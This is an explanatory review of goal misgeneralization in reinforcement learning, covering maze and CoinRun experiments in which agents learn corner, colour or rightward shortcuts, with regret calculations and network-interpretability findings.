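# Spurious shortcuts in goal-directed reinforcement learning under different goal distributions

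## Two rules that earn the same reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a spurious shortcut is a rule of behaviour that earns almost full reward during training but differs from the behaviour the designer meant to teach. The usual example is a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top right corner of nearly every training maze, a mouse that always goes to that corner earns nearly as much reward as one that goes to the cheese. Going to the cheese is the intended rule, and going to the corner is the shortcut. The difference matters when the cheese is somewhere else, because the two rules then send the mouse to different places.

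A mouse that has learned the shortcut navigates an unfamiliar maze without a wrong turn and arrives at an empty corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for this competent pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and distinguishes it from the more obvious failure in which an agent gets stuck or wanders about.

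### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the function that gives each action a probability for each observation. In modern work, a neural network computes this function. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

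The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that needs T steps earns γ to the power T − 1. With γ = 0.999, a common setting, an agent that takes a hundred steps still earns about 91 per cent of the reward. This discount favours short routes but has little other effect.

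Policy-gradient methods improve the network after each batch of episodes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use the simplest version, REINFORCE. The agent plays one episode in each of a batch of mazes. For every action the agent took, the algorithm computes the change to the network's weights that would make that action more likely, and multiplies this change by the discounted reward that followed. It then updates the weights by the average over the batch, which makes actions that led to reward more likely.

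Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a refinement that limits how far one update can shift the policy and adds a critic that learns to estimate the expected return. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO in 2022, as did Brown and Young (2026) in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

### The Procgen Maze

Many of the mazes in this research come from Procgen Benchmark or imitate it. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games, at OpenAI and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In procedural generation, a program composes each level from random numbers, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

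In the game Maze, the player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and each maze contains one piece of cheese. The generator builds each new maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the cells of a grid without closing a loop, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. Sizes range from 3×3 to 25×25. The agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and must work out where the walls, the mouse and the cheese are. A level is one such maze, with its walls, start position and goal position.

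Cobbe and colleagues were concerned with memorization. Across their sixteen games, agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. These agents seemed to make good progress, but when the sequence changed, almost nothing they had learned carried over. Varied training levels prevent this, because an agent that meets new walls in every episode has to learn how to get through mazes in general.

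It does not follow that the agent learns where to go.

### Where the goals lie

A goal distribution gives the probabilities with which goals of each position or appearance occur in training. For positions, three forms recur.

The goal may lie anywhere. This is how Procgen's Maze came originally: the generator draws the cheese's place at random.

The cheese may lie in one fixed place. In the first experiment of this kind with the game, Langosco and colleagues changed the maze generator so that the cheese always sat in the upper right corner. Later mazes often use the upper left corner, which makes no difference to the argument.

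Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions within a patch around the corner, of size 1 to 16. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes one of the networks from this work, which was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 squares. Under this kind of training, the pure corner rule is slightly wrong, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it is close, and the resulting network is a hybrid of the two rules. Mini and colleagues ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge at some square. It reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. The same trained network can therefore seek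 the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next, so "the rule the agent learned" is sometimes an idealization.

Experimenters can also mix two forms. Elliott and colleagues use an open 11×11 grid without inner walls. They put the goal in the top left corner with probability 1 − α and draw it uniformly from all the cells with probability α, the random-goal share. At α = 0 the goal is always in the corner, and at α = 1 it is equally likely to be in any cell. Between these values, changing α changes only how often the goal appears in unusual places, whereas changing the size of a region also changes which places are possible. This makes α more convenient for studying how many exceptions a learner needs.

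### Three kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts also occur in other areas of machine learning. *DynaCF* (2026), which deals with models that score text, defines a shortcut as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training distribution but do not match the intended task. Goal-directed agents can find such correlations in three places.

One is position. The goal has a customary spot, and the agent learns the spot.

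Another shortcut relies on appearance. The goal may lie anywhere, so its position is no help, but it has several visible features that always occur together. Brown and Young draw a new 8×8 maze for every episode and place in it an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. "Go to the cross" and "go to the red thing" then earn identical rewards, whichever rule the designer intended. The accompanying feature can also be a separate object. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, and a mouse can learn to look for dishes. The same problem occurs outside mazes. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a formatting cue accompanied questions that called for a web search, and when the same cue appeared beside a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web instead of running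 code.

The remaining source is the agent's own past behaviour, which can create a shortcut without the designer introducing one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In the paper's Frozen T-Maze, the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, walks down a corridor, and must finish at the goal of the matching colour. It earns +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one. Only the starting cell shows the signal, yet the agent no longer needs to remember it after settling on one path for green and a different path for purple. It can then choose the right goal from its current location alone, without losing any reward.

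Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path onto the other. PPO agents that had mastered the original maze chose the wrong goal in the icy one. During training, their score on the icy maze at first rose with their training score, and fell only after they committed to fixed routes. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, kept its performance when the store held 100,000 steps but lost it when the store held only the latest 10,000.

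The goal in this example varied from episode to episode throughout training. Varying the goal removes shortcuts that depend on its location or appearance, but the agent can still learn shortcuts that depend on its own routine. *Breaking Habits* (2025) makes the same distinction, in which a test for such habits sends the agent along other trajectories in the same environment, while the broader problem concerns environments that have changed.

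### Why new walls do not help

Suppose a generator creates a million mazes and puts the cheese in the corner of each. The shortest route to the corner is then always the shortest route to the cheese, so the rules "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce the same moves and earn the same return, however the walls are arranged. Training on a million more of these mazes would give the agent more practice at navigating but no evidence about whether the goal is the corner or the cheese.

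Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the shortcut's goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level never discourages the shortcut. In a distinguishing level, following the shortcut earns less than following the intended rule. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates a distinguishing level. It doesn't if walls seal the cheese off, because both rules then earn nothing, or if the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner, because the mouse then collects it anyway. Some random-goal levels are therefore not distinguishing, so there are somewhat fewer useful levels than α suggests.

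When all the levels are non-distinguishing, the biases of the network and the training algorithm, rather than the reward, determine which rule the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour shortcuts that use simpler features or bring reward more often.

Two rules that earn the same reward in training can also earn the same score in testing. Procgen's standard protocol trains on 500 levels and tests on new levels from the full distribution, which is a sound check against memorization. But if the cheese is always in the corner across the full distribution, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner gets a perfect score. To distinguish the two rules, the test has to move the cheese. If the shortcut is based on appearance, the test has to separate features that appeared together in training, for instance by offering a red ring and a blue cross.

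A low score in such a test is ambiguous because an incompetent agent scores badly too, so the experimenter must record where the agent went instead. An agent can also reach the goal by accident. To account for this in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs right towards a coin, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin and used that rate as a baseline.

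### What the shortcut costs

A small calculation shows how little a shortcut can lose. Let the reward be 1 for reaching the goal, without discounting, and let the agent navigate flawlessly. A share α of the levels has random goals; in the others the goal sits in the corner. An agent that follows the intended rule earns 1 everywhere. A corner-seeking agent earns 1 in the ordinary levels, and in a random-goal level it earns 1 only if it meets the goal by accident, which happens with probability p. Its average return is

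(1 − α) + αp = 1 − α(1 − p).

The shortcut therefore earns α(1 − p) less than the intended rule. This difference is its regret, the best achievable return minus the return the policy obtains. With α = 0.02 and p = 0.25, the corner-seeker earns 0.985, so its regret is 0.015. When goals can lie anywhere (α = 1), the same agent's regret is 0.75, fifty times as much.

The accident rate p depends on the maze and on the details of the shortcut. On the open 11×11 grid of Elliott and colleagues, a mouse that starts at a random cell and walks straight to the corner enters, on average, ten of the 120 cells where the goal may lie, so p is 1/12, or about 0.08. A mouse that still ends in the corner but takes a shortest route through the cheese whenever there is one collects it in 35 cases out of 120, which raises p to about 0.29. At α = 0.02, this change cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.014. A shortcut can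 therefore earn part of the remaining reward without becoming the intended rule.

How strong a training signal does such a loss provide? Cobbe and colleagues run 256 copies of a game in parallel, so a batch of 256 episodes is a reasonable yardstick. With p = 0.25:

| Random-goal share α | Average loss | Episodes in which the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000075 | one in about 520 batches |
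| 0.001 | 0.00075 | one in about 5 batches |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | about 4 per batch |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | about 19 per batch |
| 1 | 0.75 | 192 per batch |

A policy-gradient update averages over the batch, so the four failures count as only four episodes out of 256. Noise can also hide their effect. If an agent still gets lost in one level out of ten, its average reward per batch has a standard deviation of about 0.019, which is larger than the difference between the two rules.

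The signal is weaker still in plain REINFORCE. An episode that earns no reward contributes nothing to the update, because every term is multiplied by zero. The policy is pushed towards the intended rule only when the mouse strays from its route by chance and runs into the cheese. PPO's critic helps because a return below the critic's estimate makes the actions that led to it less likely, but the failed episode doesn't show which route would have been better.

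For any α above zero, the intended rule is still strictly better, and a perfect optimizer would find it. In practice, training stops at a nearly optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that follows the shortcut everywhere can count as nearly optimal when α is no larger than the tolerated shortfall. More training can help. Elliott and colleagues analyze an idealized learner that weighs regret against complexity, and derive how much experience it needs before it replaces a simpler rule with a more complex one that has lower regret. Halving the difference in regret slightly more than doubles the number of episodes required.

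## Fixed goals and the first random ones, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, a few AI safety researchers suspected that an agent could keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, but nobody had yet set out to train such an agent. Evan Hubinger, lead author of a paper on the problem that year, proposed a maze experiment that might produce one. The agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the end. The experimenter then tests it on a larger maze, with the arrow moved away from the end. The agent may get lost because it can handle only small mazes, it may go to the end as intended, or it may navigate the larger maze successfully but go to the arrow. Hubinger hoped to demonstrate the third result.

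Hubinger guessed that agents would favour shortcuts that are easy to carry out and simple to describe in terms of what the agent sees. He also saw that such a demonstration could become trivial, because an agent learning the unintended goal is not very surprising if a designer has deliberately made two goals coincide in every training level. He therefore wanted a richer environment with many possible shortcuts, perhaps a physics simulation. He also thought that the network would have to do some kind of internal search before it could have a goal that fails separately from its skills.

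A few days after Hubinger first called for such experiments, Matthew Barnett described a simpler environment. An agent walks around a maze of keys and chests. It picks up keys by stepping on them and uses one up each time it opens a chest. Only opening chests brings reward. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that just gathers keys will come across enough chests on the way to earn reward. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, and an agent that has learned to gather keys will spend its time on keys it can't use. Barnett compared this with the human appetite for calories, which helped people when food was scarce and can harm them now. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one designed to collect keys and the other to open chests, each as well as possible.

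### The first trained agents

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) turned both ideas into experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The team, which formed through the AI Safety Camp, used Procgen games instead of a physics simulation and made no assumption about whether its networks search for anything. The 2022 conference version has a new title and replaces the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed.

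For most experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network had no memory and saw only the current image. During training, the mouse had always found its cheese in the upper right corner. The team then tested it on levels from Procgen's original generator, which places the cheese randomly. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The results in this and the team's other games were consistent across ten random seeds.

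Here the visible object is the goal and the place is the shortcut, the reverse of Hubinger's proposal, in which the end of the maze was the goal and the arrow was the shortcut. The training levels would be the same whichever goal the designer intended. If the designer had wanted a mouse that goes to the corner, this agent would count as a complete success.

In CoinRun, the player starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin always lies by a wall at the far right, where the episode ends. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's user name) reports tests with coins in random but reachable places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end. It generally ignored the coin and collected it only when it happened to run into it. A published agent trained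 by other researchers behaved the same way.

The results of the keys-and-chests experiment were much as Barnett had predicted. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

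Unlike the corner and the end wall, this shortcut never matched the reward exactly. Collecting a key earns nothing by itself, even in training, but it is a step towards the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason the agent learned to seek keys is that it comes across them more often than it earns a reward. The evidence is weaker than in the other games. The team reports lower returns in the test levels, but the maximum number of chests an agent can open may differ between training and test levels, and there is no comparison with Barnett's hand-written programs. The agent's needless detours for keys are stronger evidence than the returns.

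### A wrong goal or lost competence

Saying that an agent "has learned to go to the corner" attributes a goal to it, but an agent that moves at random may also end up in a corner. The 2021 paper addressed this informally, using what philosophers call the intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. For the conference version, Langosco and colleagues replaced this with a calculation from a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors.

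The calculation compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. According to one explanation, an agent produced it, meaning something that pursues a goal. According to the other, a device produced it, meaning something that follows fixed responses and pursues nothing. Since nobody knows in advance which goal or which set of responses is at work, each explanation averages over many candidates:

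p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The weight η_agt(R) is how plausible R is before anyone has seen the behaviour. The second line has the corresponding terms for devices d. According to the conference slides by Langosco and colleagues, the agent mixture gives the probability of the trajectory if the "policy is goal-directed", and the device mixture gives it if the policy is not.

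A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The first condition excludes successful agents, which also look goal-directed, and the second excludes agents that earn little because they are broken. In the slides' example of a broken agent, a change of contrast in the CoinRun images ruins its performance.

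The team tried out the definition in a 20×20 grid with four kinds of scripted trajectory. In the first, the goal is in its usual place and the agent goes straight to it from a random start. In the wrong-goal case, the goal has moved, but the agent takes the shortest path to its old place. In the lost-competence case, the goal is in its usual place, but the agent starts from an unfamiliar square and wanders at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the one route it knows, which it then follows. In the robust case, the goal has moved and the agent goes straight to it.

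| Trajectory | Heads for the actual goal | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal position | yes | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | no | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost competence | only if it finds the known route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | yes | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the wrong-goal path, the difference of 15.9 means that the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation (with natural logarithms). This is because the candidate goals include every accessible square of the grid, including the old goal position, and an agent seeking that square would walk directly to it. The devices in this test respond only to the kind of cell in front of them, such as a wall or an empty cell, so they can't steer towards a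 distant square. Aimless wandering fits neither explanation well, but it fits the agent explanation slightly worse.

The table supports the definition but is not evidence about the trained agents, because the paths come from a script. Langosco and colleagues did not do the calculation for the mouse or the CoinRun player because, they say, it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and sensible prior weights for the goals are hard to choose. The result also depends heavily on which candidate goals are included. If the list had contained only the position of the actual goal, the wrong-goal path would have looked much less like the work of an agent. An experimenter can therefore recognize a shortcut with this method only if they have already thought of it, or at least of a class of goals that contains it.

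### Random coins and a wider patch

Langosco and colleagues tested how much variation in the coin's position would have prevented these results in CoinRun. They trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in 0 to 20 per cent of the training levels, and counted two kinds of failure. If an agent died or got stuck, they counted a failure of competence, which they measured in levels like those used in training. If it reached the end without the coin, they counted a misgeneralization, which they measured in levels where the coin's position was always random.

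When the coin was placed randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Even 2 per cent provides many examples. If an episode lasts, say, 200 steps, then 200 million steps make up a million episodes, and about 20,000 of them have the coin in an unusual place. In the 2025 experiments on choosing mazes by regret, the shares were much smaller.

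The invisible-coin baseline gives the rate at which a player that cannot see coins would miss them. Even the agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed fewer than that, so visible coins must have attracted them a little, although the end of the level attracted them far more.

In the maze, the team instead widened the patch around the corner from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger patches did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using position until the patch was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer always worked even in training.

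Mini and colleagues later examined the networks from this series and found the same tendency. The two networks trained with cheese in the smallest patches, 1×1 and 2×2, did not go for cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. For each patch size from 3 to 15, they fitted a statistical model to about 550 mazes to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. In all thirteen models, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese farther from the corner, with two other distances held constant. This was true even of the network trained with cheese throughout a 15×15 patch of the game's 25×25 grid.

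A few random coins had a large effect in CoinRun, but a lot of variation in the maze left the preference for the corner in place. Part of the reason may be that widening the region where the goal can appear differs from mixing in random goals. An open 25×25 grid with the mouse in the bottom left corner can illustrate the difference between a 5×5 goal region in the top right and a random-goal share of 2 per cent.

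The patch puts the cheese outside the exact corner in 24 levels out of 25, but never more than eight steps from it. The mixture leaves the cheese in the corner in at least 98 levels out of 100, but puts it more than eight steps away in about 1.9 per cent of levels. Measured by the cheese's average distance from the corner, the patch gives more varied training, with an average of four steps against about half a step for the mixture.

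A mouse could learn to walk to the patch first and turn towards the cheese only when it gets there. On the open grid, the patch is on the way to every possible cheese position, so this rule earns full reward in every training level, and more such levels would never distinguish it from the intended rule. With the mixture, which includes a few fully random goals, the same mouse misses most of the cheese that lies far from the corner. It loses less than 2 per cent of the reward on average, but it can avoid that loss only by going for the cheese wherever it is. Widening the patch therefore rules out a cruder shortcut but not this one, whereas a few fully random goals reduce the reward for both.

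Walls make the contrast less clear. Because a Procgen maze has only one route between any two squares, two neighbouring squares in the patch may lie at the ends of different corridors, and a mouse that enters the patch by the wrong corridor has to walk a long way back. Such levels favour the intended rule only weakly, since with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 40 steps reduces the reward by about 4 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues capture this difference of degree by calling a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the shortcut's goal falls more than C short of the best possible return. A maze with a 40-step detour is distinguishing for a C of 0.01 but not for a C of 0.1. A maze where the mouse never finds the cheese is distinguishing for almost any C.

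Maze size also matters. A 5×5 patch completely covers the smallest mazes, and a 15×15 patch covers every maze up to that size, so the cheese can be anywhere in those levels. Enlarging the patch therefore adds levels with fully random goals, first in small mazes and then in larger ones, which may partly explain why position influences the agent less when the patch is large.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the maze experiment with patches up to size 10 and trained for fewer steps, 75 million. Their ordinary agents also came closer to the intended rule as the patch grew. They then tried to repair the agents with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They paused training and ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better run from each pair it was shown, and they fitted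 a new reward function to its choices. Training then continued in the original mazes with the new reward function.

This improved the agents' test reward for patch sizes 2 to 7 and 9, most clearly for size 4, but had no effect for size 1. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvements to a penalty in the learned reward for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. That would also explain the failure at size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner in training and the penalty never applies.

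Langosco and colleagues tried mixing only in CoinRun and widening only in the maze, so their results don't establish that mixing works better than widening. The games also differ in other ways. In CoinRun, the shortcut leads past many of the random coins, and a player who wants one often needs only a small detour or a jump. In a maze, the route to the cheese may lead away from the corner starting at the first fork. A fair comparison would need both kinds of variation in the same game.

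### Several shortcuts, one behaviour

Moving the coin shows that the agent has not learned to go to the coin, but not what it has learned instead. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post by two participants in a summer school on AI alignment, points out that several goals fit the behaviour in training: picking up the coin and going to the end of the level, just going to the end, or always travelling to the right. The post suggests that the agent is likely to learn the simplest of these. A goal that needs fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it takes up a larger part of the space of possible networks, and a search through that space is more likely to find it. The post presents this as an untested intuition.

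Langosco and colleagues raise the same objection to their own work, writing that the CoinRun agent may really be heading for a tall wall that faces left. They reply that they only need to show that some plausible shortcut explains the behaviour. That is enough for their main claim, because the agent misses the coin whichever shortcut is the right one, but it is not enough to predict what the agent will do in another kind of level. An agent that seeks walls and an agent that runs right would behave differently if the wall stood somewhere else. The team therefore tested the two ideas against each other, examining the PPO agent's critic separately from its actor, which chooses the moves.

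The critic had evidently learned that reward comes at the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. The team collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage. The team also computed which pixels most influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

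If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, it should stay at the wall. To test this, the team let the agent walk through the end wall into the space beyond. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor moved past that spot. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, neither of which the designer wanted.

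The actor and critic could disagree because "keep going right" and "go to the wall" produced the same moves in the training levels. Each episode ended when the player reached the coin at the wall, so the agent never had to stop there. The critic guides the actor's learning during training but takes no part in choosing moves afterwards. Langosco and colleagues therefore warn that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true values.

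The result of 114 out of 114 rules out an actor that goes to the wall and stays there, but it is weaker evidence for a goal of moving right. The space behind the wall was unlike anything in training, and a network without memory has to produce some move for every image. If "right" was the most common move in training, it may be the network's default move for unfamiliar images. The behaviour would be the same, but under the team's own definition it would belong to a device rather than an agent. The two tests are also slightly at odds with the invisible-coin baseline, which indicated that visible coins had some influence on the agent's path. The actor could be weakly attracted to coins even if the critic's value estimates don't depend on them, but then the actor learned something besides "move right".

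### Inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues examined a maze agent's network to find out what it had learned. They chose the 3.5-million-parameter hybrid network trained with the goal in the 5×5 patch, and studied its behaviour first.

Three distances predicted whether the mouse chose the cheese or the corner. It was more likely to take the cheese if the cheese was near the top right corner, a few steps from the fork where the two routes part, or close to the fork in a straight line. The first effect is left over from the region where the cheese was placed during training. The number of steps matters to any agent with discounted rewards. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the mouse has to go around walls and this distance doesn't determine how far it walks. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it appears close by in the image.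 They are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. Their caution is justified, because in the models for the other patch sizes the effect of straight-line distance was zero in three cases and reversed in one.

They then looked for the part of the network that responds to the cheese. The layers of such a network turn the image into stacks of small grids of numbers, called channels, which preserve the picture's rough layout. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values at the cheese's position, wherever it was.

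Mini and colleagues tested whether the eleven channels that activate at the cheese also affect the mouse's moves. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence the route mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

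Mini and colleagues next changed a single number. They set the value at a chosen position in one of the eleven channels to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers alone. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding place in the maze. It did so less reliably the farther that place was from the route to the top right corner, so the corner still attracted it. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not find those parts.

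They also weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference between the two sets of numbers while the mouse was choosing its moves. In most mazes the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference did not strengthen the pursuit. To strengthen the mouse's tendency to head for the top right corner, they compared the original maze with a version in which an open path led there. Adding this difference drew the mouse towards the corner, and combining it with the cheese subtraction produced both effects at once.

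These experiments rule out, at least for this network, the simple explanation that the mouse goes to the corner because it never learned to recognize cheese. It detects cheese far outside the patch where it found cheese in training, yet in some mazes it still walks past the cheese. Subtracting the difference for the corner did not make the mouse any less likely to go there, so Mini and colleagues could switch off much of the intended rule but not the shortcut.

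## Colour or shape, 2022 to 2023

When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse can find it without learning what it looks like. Langosco and colleagues also built the opposite case, in which the goal was always a yellow line but its position in each maze was random. Learning a position no longer helped, but "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned the same reward in every training level. For the test, the team replaced the yellow line with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, with some exclusions).

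In the 2021 version of the work, which used different objects, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow gem. It then almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. Both results suggest that these agents follow colour rather than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is a study of the reason. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents, tested them in more than 10 million episodes, and reached a rather different description of what the agents had learned.

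### A cleaner maze

They first found that the original test was flawed. The game draws its mazes at 512×512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64×64 version, in which a square of the largest maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line completely in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. In many test levels, then, the agent could not see the red line and so had no choice to make. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Finally, one object could block the only route to the other.

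Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these problems. They used only 5×5 mazes without dead ends, drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, and ended each test episode as soon as the agent reached either object. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. Their first agent also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the missing lines alone had not caused the original result.

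In 1,000 unseen levels, they measured how often the agent reached a given object first and how long an episode lasted on average. Episode length shows whether the agent is still competent, since a trained agent needs about 4 steps and one that moves at random needs 96. As in CoinRun, they used an invisible object to measure accidental hits. The agent stepped on it in about 20 per cent of levels, so they count 80 per cent as a full preference.

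### The same training, a hundred times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Here the seed determines the network's initial weights and the training levels.

Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Several had no preference but still moved competently. This agrees with the 2022 result. But when the line was green, many of the same 100 agents preferred it, while others still went to the gem. Some pairs of fully competent agents had opposite preferences, even though their training differed only in the seed. When the line was blue, the agents preferred the gem again, and some became less competent.

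Whether the agent appears to prefer colour to shape therefore depends on the colour of the test line. If Langosco and colleagues had used a green line, they might have reported no consistent preference.

### What yellow looks like to the network

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores an image. The network receives three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A pure yellow pixel has the values (255, 255, 0), so on a black background a yellow line is bright in the red and green grids and missing from the blue one.

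A network that steers towards the bright object in the red grid and one that steers towards the bright object in the green grid would both find the yellow line in every training level, take the same route to it and get the same return. Neither would get a higher return by learning to use the other grid as well. This leaves out the walls and the mouse, which have colours of their own.

New colours separate the two networks:

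| Objects in the test | Network that uses red | Network that uses green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and green line | detects only the red line | detects only the green line |
| Red line and yellow gem | detects both | detects only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | detects only the gem | detects both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | detects only the gem | detects only the gem |

When a network detects both objects, they are equally bright in its grid and differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suppose the network then goes to the line. Their explanation is mainly about colour, but it relies on shape to break these ties. A network that ignored shape would go to whichever object was nearer and would seem to have no preference.

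The network that uses green should therefore choose the green line over the yellow gem, and the yellow gem over the red line. Both choices follow the same rule, although the first looks like a preference for shape and the second like a preference for colour.

### How far the explanation goes

The red and green lines divided the agents differently, though they should have done so in similar ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, most of the difference disappeared. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both the red and green grids.

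The account also predicts that agents which prefer green lines to red ones will prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference explained 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. A network that used only green would not do that, because it would not detect the red line. This agent may also have learned the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green.

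In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no misgeneralization, because such a line appears only in the red channel and the agents had no arbitrary choice of channel to make. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks just like the goal from training, but only about half of the agents pursued it. The others pursued the red gem.

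Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. The agents that went to the gem were presumably reacting to the green in the yellow line. For a related test, the researchers suggest that such agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. Something similar could be happening here, but nobody has checked. The single-channel account therefore explains a good part of the behaviour of agents trained on yellow lines, but much less of the behaviour of agents trained on red ones.

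### One agent in five hundred

The largest experiment used a white line, which is bright in all three grids and so can be detected in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on it and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A network that relied on blue would behave this way, since the yellow line is missing from the blue grid. Two other agents did not prefer the white line from their training to a yellow line, as if they ignored blue. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour.

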